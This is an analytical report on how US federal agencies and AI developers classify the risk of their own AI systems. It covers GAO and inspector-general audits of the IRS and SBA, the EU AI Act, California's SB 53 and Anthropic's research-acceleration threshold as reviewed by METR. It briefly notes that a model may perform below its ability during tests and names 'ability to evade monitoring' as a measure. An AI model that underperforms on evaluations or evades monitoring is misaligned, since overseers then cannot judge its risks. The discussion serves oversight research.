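People can rarely tell from an inventory entry alone whether a system's risk label is wrong, because the entry seldom describes how employees use the system's output. Auditors can interview those employees and read the agency's files, but most audits have tested whether inventories are complete, not whether the risk labels are right.

### Who can question a label

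An agency's Chief AI Officer can reverse an official's decision that a presumed high-impact use of AI is not high-impact, but outside checkers have less direct powers.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can do about a label it disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMB | Full entries, including those withheld from the public, and the paperwork behind a label on request | Press the agency, whose budget it reviews |
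| GAO | Records and staff of many agencies | Recommend a change and report to Congress |
| Inspector general | Records and staff of one agency, and its contractors' documents by subpoena | Recommend a change to the agency's leaders and report to Congress |
| Congress | Whatever it requests or subpoenas | Hold hearings, withhold money or pass a law |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that someone brings | Order the release of records or overturn an unlawful decision |
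| Journalists and advocacy groups | Public inventories, leaks and records they obtain under FOIA | Publish what they find, or sue |

An inspector general is an independent official who audits and investigates one agency from within. Neither GAO nor an inspector general can change an agency's risk label. The agency can reject their recommendations, or accept them but not carry them out.

OMB has the best view of agencies' risk labels, but it is unclear how often it asks for the paperwork behind them. In a September 2025 review, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it, and ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. GAO wrote that OMB "may consider AI" when it oversees agencies' information resources, which does not show that OMB does so regularly. OMB officials declined to meet GAO for that review, although they had given interviews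 for its July 2025 report on generative AI.

Courts can compel an agency to act, but members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a White House memorandum such as M-25-21. Someone harmed by a system would more likely challenge the resulting decision, such as the loss of a benefit, and might use the system's risk label as evidence. Democracy Forward's lawsuit sought access to records and did not challenge a label.

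### GAO's audit of the early inventories

GAO published the broadest audit so far in December 2023. It examined the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 of the 24 largest agencies, all but the Defense Department.

The auditors used the government's 2021 instructions and template to list the information that every entry had to contain, then compared each agency's inventory with that list. They also ran electronic tests for missing data, duplicates, outliers and typing errors, looked for uses that the instructions told agencies to exclude, and questioned the officials who knew the data.

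Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which about 200 were in operation. The other three reported none. Five of the 20 gave all the required information for every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. For example, some left out a use's life-cycle stage or whether they could release the entry to the public. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

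The 75% figure is the share of inventories with problems, not the share of entries, and a few blank fields could put an agency among the 15. The audit also did not cover risk labels, which did not exist until 2024.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In each of 15 recommendations, it asked one agency to fill in the missing information in its inventory and bring the inventory into line with the instructions. Most of the rest concerned other AI duties, such as issuing guidance or estimating how many AI specialists the government needed. Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. OMB accepted one of the two recommendations it received and rejected the other.

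By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations, according to GAO's later review. None of the four was about correcting an inventory. The Office of Personnel Management had completed two on programs for rotating staff between agencies, and the Transportation Department had completed a third by sending OMB a plan. The fourth asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy. GAO closed it in July 2024 because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already contained a list of actions and deadlines. President Trump revoked that order six months later.

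The count may have risen since July 2025, and it probably makes agencies look more negligent than they were. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed the fix, and agencies have since published new inventories on different forms. Still, the Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and Interior departments had promised to correct their inventories by the end of 2024, and GAO had not confirmed that any had done so. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as proof of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained.

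GAO has continued to use the inventories despite these problems. For its July 2025 report, it checked 11 agencies' entries for duplicates and missing data and asked the agencies to confirm which uses involved generative AI. It judged the data reliable enough for a general overview, which showed the number of uses rising from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Such an overview does not require correct risk labels, and GAO did not report testing them.

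### Two audits of the IRS

For its March 2026 audit of the IRS, GAO could see the agency's internal inventory as well as the public one. It checked whether employees had filled in the required fields and whether the dates were consistent, and it interviewed people responsible for particular tools. Besides the missing tools described earlier, GAO found at least one quality problem in each of 62 entries, in an inventory with 126 active uses. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or life-cycle stage.

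GAO did not assess whether the IRS had labeled its uses correctly, but two of its findings are relevant to that question. The first concerns a model that the IRS built to help select tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units now use it to choose returns for audits aimed at catching noncompliance, and the IRS listed all three applications in one entry. GAO thought each should have its own entry, partly so that the IRS could decide whether it was high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because the three had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, since the same score can have different consequences in a research program and an enforcement program.

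In a footnote, GAO also mentioned two fraud detection tools that make decisions without human review. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund when the tax return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterward. The second tool's output is a principal basis for the pause, so whether the tool is high-impact depends on whether delaying a refund counts as a significant effect, which it could for a family that needs the money. GAO did not discuss either tool's label in the footnote.

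The audit also found that of the 61 uses in the June 2025 inventory that the IRS could have made public, only 25 appeared in the Treasury Department's inventory in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that the Treasury had withheld some of the others, or that the IRS had done so at the request of the people responsible for the tools. Such a request is not in itself a legal ground for withholding an entry. The IRS may have since retired some of the missing uses or reported them as common commercial tools. In a supplement to the audit, GAO (2026) published details of 57 uses from the internal inventory, more than twice as many as the Treasury had listed.

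The IRS had dismantled much of its own checking by then. Under its 2024 policy, a team of specialists from several business units reviewed each AI use before deployment, and a board then reviewed those the team considered high-risk. The IRS suspended both reviews in March 2025, citing changes in federal requirements. The office that ran the inventory also lost more than three quarters of its staff and stopped reviewing the quality of entries. The business units therefore had little central review when the IRS prepared its 2025 inventory.

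The IRS (2026) restored a second review in a policy it issued that February. A manager who decides that a presumed high-impact use does not qualify must justify the decision in writing. The team of specialists then reviews it and tells the board whether they agree, and the board makes the final decision. The policy is stricter than M-25-21 but has the same gap, because a manager who simply labels a tool "not high-impact" avoids the second review.

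The second audit looked at safeguards. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, describes a September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS. The auditors asked how the IRS made sure that the data behind its AI was good enough. IRS staff said they had checked the data, but only one of the five cases the auditors examined had documents describing the tests. Managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made documentation a priority.

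Five cases are too few to generalize about the IRS, but they show why a "yes" in the inventory's safeguard fields is weak evidence. An agency may believe it has tested a system and still be unable to prove it.

The IRS agreed with the auditors and said it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data. It promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. If the IRS kept those systems running after the deadline without an assessment or a waiver, it broke OMB's rule.

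### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

An auditor openly disputed a risk label at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs small-business loans and distributed emergency loans during the pandemic. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure GAO Warns*, the agency published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, which officials described as "not close to full implementation". FedScoop lists the SBA among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses.

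In May 2026, GAO found that the SBA had not consistently reported its AI uses, and it recommended policies to make sure the agency did so every year. An earlier GAO report, according to MeriTalk, found that the SBA had used machine learning to help look for fraud in pandemic loans and had never publicly reported it.

That September, the SBA's inspector general issued an advisory on how well the agency was following OMB's AI requirements. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, no complete AI strategy and a governance board that had never met. The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot program meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Auditors believed the program met OMB's definition of high-impact, but SBA managers told them it did not, "even though the model would be potentially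 flagging loans as fraudulent".

In this case, a flag could lead to a criminal investigation of a business owner. In July the SBA announced it was expanding its work with the software company Palantir to "identify, investigate, and help prosecute" pandemic loan fraud. Bracken links the pilot to a $300,000 contract the SBA signed with Palantir in January. The managers may have reasoned, as other agencies have, that a flag only prompts a person to investigate.

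The inspector general's opinion that the tool is high-impact deserves some weight because the office has good reason to want fraud detection to succeed. The office reported helping to recover more than $30 billion in improper pandemic loan payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA’s Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress*. Hostility to AI or to fraud investigations is therefore unlikely to explain its opinion.

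Even so, the case is a disagreement between an auditor and an agency, not a proven misclassification. It is also unclear whether the SBA was required to list the pilot. If the pilot began with the January contract, it started after the deadline for submitting the 2025 inventory to OMB, though before the SBA published its list in March. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to keep their public lists current. FedScoop quotes GAO's May report as describing an SBA pilot that tests AI's ability to report fraud, which may be the same program or an earlier one.

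The firmest finding is that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so its report that it had none meant very little. Some of the other agencies that flagged nothing may also have lacked a process, but readers cannot tell which ones from the inventory.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The two that directly concern the inventory are to collect every AI use and update the list at least once a year, and to develop a better way to identify high-impact uses. The inspector general will close the recommendations when the SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out. As Bracken describes them, none requires the SBA to relabel the fraud pilot, so the agency could assess the pilot under the new process and give it the same label.

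In May, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI use every year. CongressDocket, a bill tracker, lists a measure that would order the agency to follow GAO's recommendations and send Congress a plan within 45 days. A law would be harder to ignore than GAO's advice, but the recommendations concern whether the SBA discloses its AI, so an inventory full of wrong labels could satisfy them.

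### Speed and access

Journalists and researchers have noticed more changes of label than auditors have, mostly by comparing old and new versions of public inventories.

Auditors are much slower. GAO spent 20 months on its 2023 audit, and agencies were already reporting under new instructions when it was published. GAO spent 23 months on the IRS audit, and by the time it was published, the IRS inventory it had examined was nine months old and the IRS had just replaced its AI policy. An agency could relabel a system, use it for a year and retire it before an audit of that length was finished.

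Reporters usually cannot find out why a label changed, because agencies do not have to answer their questions. An inspector general can ask for the written determination and interview the official who made it. SBA managers explained their view of the fraud pilot to auditors, and outsiders know about the disagreement only because the inspector general published it.

### Complete inventories and correct labels

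An inventory can be complete and still have wrong labels. Suppose an agency uses AI to reject job applicants without human review, fills in every required field for the tool and labels it "not high-impact". The entry would pass tests like those GAO ran in 2023, which checked for blank fields, duplicates and uses that did not belong on the list.

Veterans Affairs would have failed a completeness test in 2025 because it left safeguard answers blank, yet it flagged more high-impact uses than any other agency. Auditors therefore cannot estimate how many labels are wrong by counting blank fields.

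Checking whether an agency classified a tool's risk correctly takes more work than checking whether it left a field blank. An auditor has to find out what employees do with the tool's output, how often they depart from it and what happens to the people affected. The IRS stopped its own quality reviews in 2025 partly because they required meetings with the staff responsible for each tool. An agency can also dispute an auditor's reading of "principal basis" more easily than a finding that a field is blank.

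Of the audits described here, only the SBA inspector general's is reported to have disputed a label, and only one. That is little evidence about other labels, because the auditors did not choose the pilot at random. None of these audits relabeled a random sample of entries using OMB's definition. Inspectors general at other departments may also have examined labels, but without a random sample the error rate is unknown.

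The audits published so far are compatible with agencies having missed about 30 high-impact uses or about 300. The 2025 file contains about 3,050 entries that agencies labeled "not high-impact" or left without a label. If 1% of them are really high-impact, agencies have missed about 30, which is few compared with the 445 they reported. If 10% are, agencies have missed about 300, and the reported total leaves out roughly two in five high-impact uses.

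## Self-classification in rules for more capable AI

Several rules for companies that develop or sell AI also let the company that would bear the duties make the first decision about risk. The rules differ mainly in what that decision depends on and who can overrule it.

| Rule | What the classification depends on | Who decides first | Who can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, listed uses | How much the system influences decisions | The provider | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
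| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly the computation used in training | The provider, who must notify the Commission | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Computation and revenue, then the developer's own thresholds | The developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| White House Accord | The company's own standards | The company | Nobody, because the pledges are voluntary |
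| Company safety policies | The company's own thresholds | The company | Nobody directly |

In EU law, a *provider* is the company or public body that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name.

### Declaring a listed use not high-risk in Europe

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that are high-risk by default, in areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration. A provider can still declare that its system is not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, this exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must intend the system to do one of four things:

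1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

"Materially influencing" is closer to OMB's 2024 phrase "significantly influence" than to "principal basis", so a provider would find it harder to argue that a score does not matter because a person makes the final decision. Providers also cannot claim the exemption for any system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their behavior, reliability or finances. A model that scores 10,000 benefit recipients to decide whose file to check would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe, whatever the staff do with the scores.

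The four conditions could more easily exempt tools that process documents. The US health department described its tool for notices about separated children as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points", which is close to the European wording about a narrow procedural task.

All four conditions also depend on what the provider intends. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, takes the same approach to AI inside regulated products. Such AI can be high-risk if it has a safety function, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the provider determines whether safety is an intended purpose. A provider may never see how its customers use a system, whereas a federal agency can at least watch its own employees use one.

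A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to national authorities on request. The European Commission's *Article 49* also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The final Omnibus kept it, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information required. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* shows that the deletions include the "short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk.

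The provider still has to state which of the four conditions it relies on, so readers will learn, for example, that a company considers its product a "preparatory task", but not why. That is about as informative as the Justice Department's standard sentence. For policing and migration, the entry goes into a non-public part of the database, and even there the provider does not have to name the condition.

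The registration duty also has the same gap as M-25-21. It applies only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the Annex III list and then claims the exemption. A provider that decides its system is not on the list does not have to register it, much as an agency can choose "not high-impact" without giving a reason.

Europe has much stronger enforcement, at least in its written rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority with good reason to doubt a label must evaluate the system and can order the provider to comply. A provider faces a fine if it chose the lower label to avoid the rules, or if it made an honest mistake and fails to fix it in time.

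This distinction is fair, but it weakens the incentive to choose the right label. If a provider with a plausible argument for the lower label is caught, the main consequence is having to add the safeguards late. Like a federal agency, the provider therefore saves money on average by trying the lower label first.

Nobody yet knows how well this will work, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026, but the law firm Paul Weiss reported that they were still in draft in July.

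### Europe's computing threshold

A provider of a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many different tasks, has less freedom. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model as

F = 6 × N × D

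where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. People can still disagree about what to count, such as the computation used to generate training data, but there is less to argue about than with "principal basis".

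Halving the number of parameters would reduce the total to 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The presumption would no longer apply, but the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but unlike under OMB's presumption, the rebuttal has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks.

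Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover and order models off the market. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

Counting operations determines only which models are covered. The provider still assesses the risks of its own model and chooses how to reduce them, though the Commission can intervene. The threshold can also miss a dangerous model built with little computation, and the Commission has to update it as training becomes more efficient.

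### California's SB 53 and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also starts with numerical thresholds. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains the thresholds it uses to identify models capable of contributing to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer chooses these thresholds, and no regulator has to approve them. A developer that sets a very high threshold can therefore comply without ever classifying a model as dangerous.

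SB 53 is stricter than M-25-21 about changes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026, leaves even more to companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describe its commitments as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and it is only "morally binding", according to the Free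 Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31 each company will form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

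The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the companies' own standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also doesn't include one for publishing an audit, which matters because some New York employers paid for audits of their hiring tools and then kept the results private.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Under its own safety policy, a company both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The best-documented example is Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which might let models improve faster than people can check them.

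METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about this risk twice in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response.

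In August, Anthropic rated the risk as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), describes the company as less sure of its rating than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

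On November 5, METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

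This does not prove the August classification was wrong. An expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold, so the decision was partly a forecast, and Anthropic had three more months of evidence by November. The case resembles the dispute over the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot, in which an informed outsider disagreed with a classification that depended on judgment.

Even the measured part leaves room for judgment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace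 to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the earlier rate. A company with a threshold of 1.8 would have crossed it if the threshold counted all acceleration, but not if it counted only the part due to AI.

METR had far more access than any reader of the federal inventory. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But Anthropic could redact what METR published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

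### The proposal to use perplexity

Companies would have less room for interpretation if they all used the same number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one in November 2026. According to the summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), labs would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits of this kind at the end of November.

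Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns from feedback on its answers. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the test format. A limit could also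 push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate what loss misses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had set a limit at a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it but o3 would not have, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, calculated the scores itself, but its own models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

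The possibility of gaming matters most for self-classification. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls but not how low it is. A developer close to a limit could, for instance, train on less code of the kind in its test, which would raise its measured loss but might leave the model almost as capable. An agency can similarly describe a use more narrowly until it no longer seems to fit OMB's definition.

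These objections apply to loss alone, whereas Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. Kaplan also wants several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But METR's review of Anthropic suggests that experts will disagree about at least the last one.

### Which inventory failures would recur

The failures found in the federal inventory are more likely to recur under Europe's rules for listed uses than under rules for the most capable models.

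| Inventory failure | Listed uses in Europe | The most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Likely | Unlikely for released models, plausible for internal ones |
| Narrow reading of the test | Likely, except for systems that profile people | Plausible |
| Unexplained downgrade | Likely | Unlikely under the EU threshold, plausible under company policies |
| Escape by stage | Likely | Plausible |
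| Label without safeguards | Plausible | At least one reported case |

Small products are the easiest to omit. IRS officials had not known that their identity verification contractor used AI, and a European software company could just as easily fail to notice that one feature of its product is on the Annex III list. Large models are much harder to overlook because, as the European Commission notes, only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk, and training one costs tens of millions. But a company could use such a model internally for months before releasing it, and internal use creates the risk of accelerated research. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

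Downgrades could be as hard to trace in the EU database as in the US inventory. A provider that reclassifies a system as not high-risk fills in the form for exempt systems, which, like OMB's 2025 form, has no field for the previous classification. The European rules for general-purpose models do not have this problem, because a provider cannot, on its own, remove a model from the Commission's list.

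Providers of systems for listed uses can also avoid the high-risk rules by releasing them early. The Omnibus applies those rules to a system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider of hiring software therefore has a reason to release it before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. The US pilot exemption is similarly easy to apply too broadly.

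Europe has partly closed this gap for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, since they plan their computing needs in advance. Company policies and the White House Accord leave companies more discretion, because the company decides when a test version has become a deployed model.

Safeguards can also fail after a company has classified its models correctly. Anthropic disclosed in August that an automatic filter, part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. As with the IRS data checks that auditors could not verify, nobody had good evidence that the safeguard worked. Anthropic did report its own mistake and revise its earlier risk rating, which agencies have rarely done in the inventory.

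### How frontier developers differ from federal agencies

A regulator could examine every leading AI developer individually. Repeating METR's eleven-week assessment at all six companies that signed the Accord would take about 165 person-weeks, or fewer than four full-time employees for a year, while spending two days on each of the 3,611 entries in the federal inventory would take about 32 person-years. But with so few companies, each mistake matters more, because one model can serve millions of people.

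Anyone with access to the most capable models can also test their abilities, while the risk of an agency's tool depends on how employees use it. This advantage is shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A model may also perform below its ability during a test.

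Companies have more to gain from a lower label than agency officials do, because it can bring them revenue and a lead over their rivals rather than just convenience. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, and the correct classification would cost it $30 million in safeguards and delay. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so the fine alone would deter a false label if the chance of discovery were above 5%. California's $1 million penalty would not be enough even if discovery were certain. If a delay let a competitor take $600 million in business, neither fine would deter the developer, although lawsuits and damage to its reputation still might.

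General-purpose models create a different problem because they have no single use to classify, as with Microsoft Copilot in the federal inventory. If an employer in Europe takes a chatbot sold as a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. This leaves the classification decision to thousands of organizations, many of which will have no more expertise than a small federal agency.

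Labels also go out of date faster for these models. An ultrasound scanner does much the same job from year to year, whereas o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. A developer that classified a model after pretraining could miss most of such an improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses METR's findings to suggest that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, though he calls the extrapolation naive. Even at the pace METR estimated, AI would make about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, between yearly updates like the federal inventory's.

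### The argument that agency paperwork says little about AI companies

A reasonable objection is that the inventory is a poor guide to how frontier companies behave. Agencies are short of AI expertise, whereas frontier companies employ the people who build the models and design the tests. The companies also have more to lose, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. An agency that leaves an inventory field blank usually faces at most a critical article.

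Anthropic's conduct gives this argument some support. The company let METR examine its internal evidence and then announced, based partly on expectations, that it had crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to what the company's internal risk teams have. No federal agency described here has offered outsiders anything similar.

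But expertise mainly prevents mistakes caused by confusion or a lack of staff, and does much less to counter incentives. People who understood the subject very well wrote Anthropic's August report, and METR still found that it understated the acceleration. Anthropic also volunteered for the review, so its record may be better than that of companies that would refuse one. New York's hiring law had a similar problem, since the employers that published audits were not a random sample.

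The objection is also weaker for the many classifications that frontier companies will not make. Software vendors, employers and public authorities will often make these decisions under Europe's rules for listed uses. Like federal agencies, they will have to judge how much a system's output influences people, often without measuring it.

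## Changes that could make self-classification more reliable

Anyone who classifies their own AI, whether a federal agency or a software vendor, can mislabel it because of self-interest, confusion or lack of time. Six changes could help, and most already exist somewhere in partial form.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Closest example in 2025 or 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasons for every downgrade | Unexplained changes of label | US agencies must explain rebutted presumptions, but not other low-risk labels |
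| Permanent identifiers and change logs | Lost history | US agencies assign identifiers but may leave them off public lists |
| A test of whether AI is part of the decision | Narrow readings of "principal basis" | California's inventory of state systems |
| A presumption that only an outside body can lift | Agencies excusing their own tools | EU rules for the largest general-purpose models |
| Penalties for false labels | Labels chosen to avoid work | EU fines, which do not yet apply to listed uses such as hiring |
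| Random audits of low-risk labels | Errors that nobody looks for | None of the audits described so far |

### Written reasons for every downgrade

Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every move into or out of a high-risk category. Agencies would record the old and new labels, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed.

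That last item would have shown whether the Justice Department downgraded its records search tool, LexisNexis Accurint, because investigators had started using it differently or because the department was applying new criteria.

Explaining each downgrade would take little staff time. Agencies downgraded only 44 of the uses that researchers could trace from 2024 to 2025. If each explanation took a full day to write, one person could write them all for the whole government in about nine weeks.

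It is less clear that written reasons make labels more accurate. Many of the justifications agencies wrote in 2025 were template text. A better form would ask for facts about the agency's workflow, as the OPM memo's model wording does. Das and colleagues also suggest marking any statement an agency uses for several entries. Readers would then see that a single sentence covers 32 tools.

Auditors can also check specific reasons. If the health department wrote that its staff read every original notice about a separated child before acting, an auditor could find out whether they do.

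### Permanent identifiers and change logs

An agency could avoid explaining a downgrade by listing the system under a new name. To prevent this, Das and colleagues want each use to keep the same public identifier from year to year, with links between entries that an agency has renamed, merged, split or moved. Old answers and retired entries would stay visible, with the dates they applied. OMB would also keep a log of changes to its questions and the rules about who must answer them.

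Brookings says OMB's combined file should, at a minimum, include consistent identifiers. This would take little work because agencies already assign them. Researchers could then stop matching entries by name and find out what happened to most of the 79 flagged uses from 2024 that have no recognizable entry in 2025. If OMB also published the identifiers of withheld entries, but not their contents, the public would at least know how many uses each agency keeps off its list.

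Das and colleagues also recommend replacing blanks with separate codes for a missing answer, a pending update, a requirement that has ended, an answer withheld by law and a question that does not apply. An answer about safeguards can disappear because OMB dropped the question, the agency changed the label or left the field empty, or the system itself changed, and the newest file looks the same in all four cases. With separate codes, Veterans Affairs' answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which seem never to have reached OMB's file, could have appeared there as pending.

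Keeping a history of labels makes a suspicious change much easier to notice, though it does not prevent a wrong label. Canada could try this in the second version of its register. Das and colleagues expect the new version to overwrite the old one unless it has permanent identifiers and a record of changes.

### A test of whether AI is part of the decision

Under Sorelle Friedler's simpler test, a use is high-impact if AI is part of the decision-making process. This should reduce disagreements like one that Brookings found within the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not" whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for a decision. Both agencies could be right under OMB's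 definition, but Friedler's test would require both to use the high-impact label.

The drawback of a broad test is that many more systems would need safeguards. If all 110 uses that agencies exempted from the presumption in 2025 became high-impact, the total would rise by about a quarter, from 445 to 555. At the hypothetical cost of $400,000 per system used earlier, that would add $44 million. The increase could be much larger, because search and transcription tools also contribute to decisions. A broad test also does little if nobody checks the answers, as California's first inventory showed.

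A compromise would be to keep "principal basis" as the test for full safeguards, but require a short account of human oversight whenever AI plays a part in a decision. Das and colleagues list what such an account should contain:

- when a person reviews the output;
- what other evidence that person receives;
- whether they can reject the output;
- how much training and time they have;
- how someone affected can contest the result.

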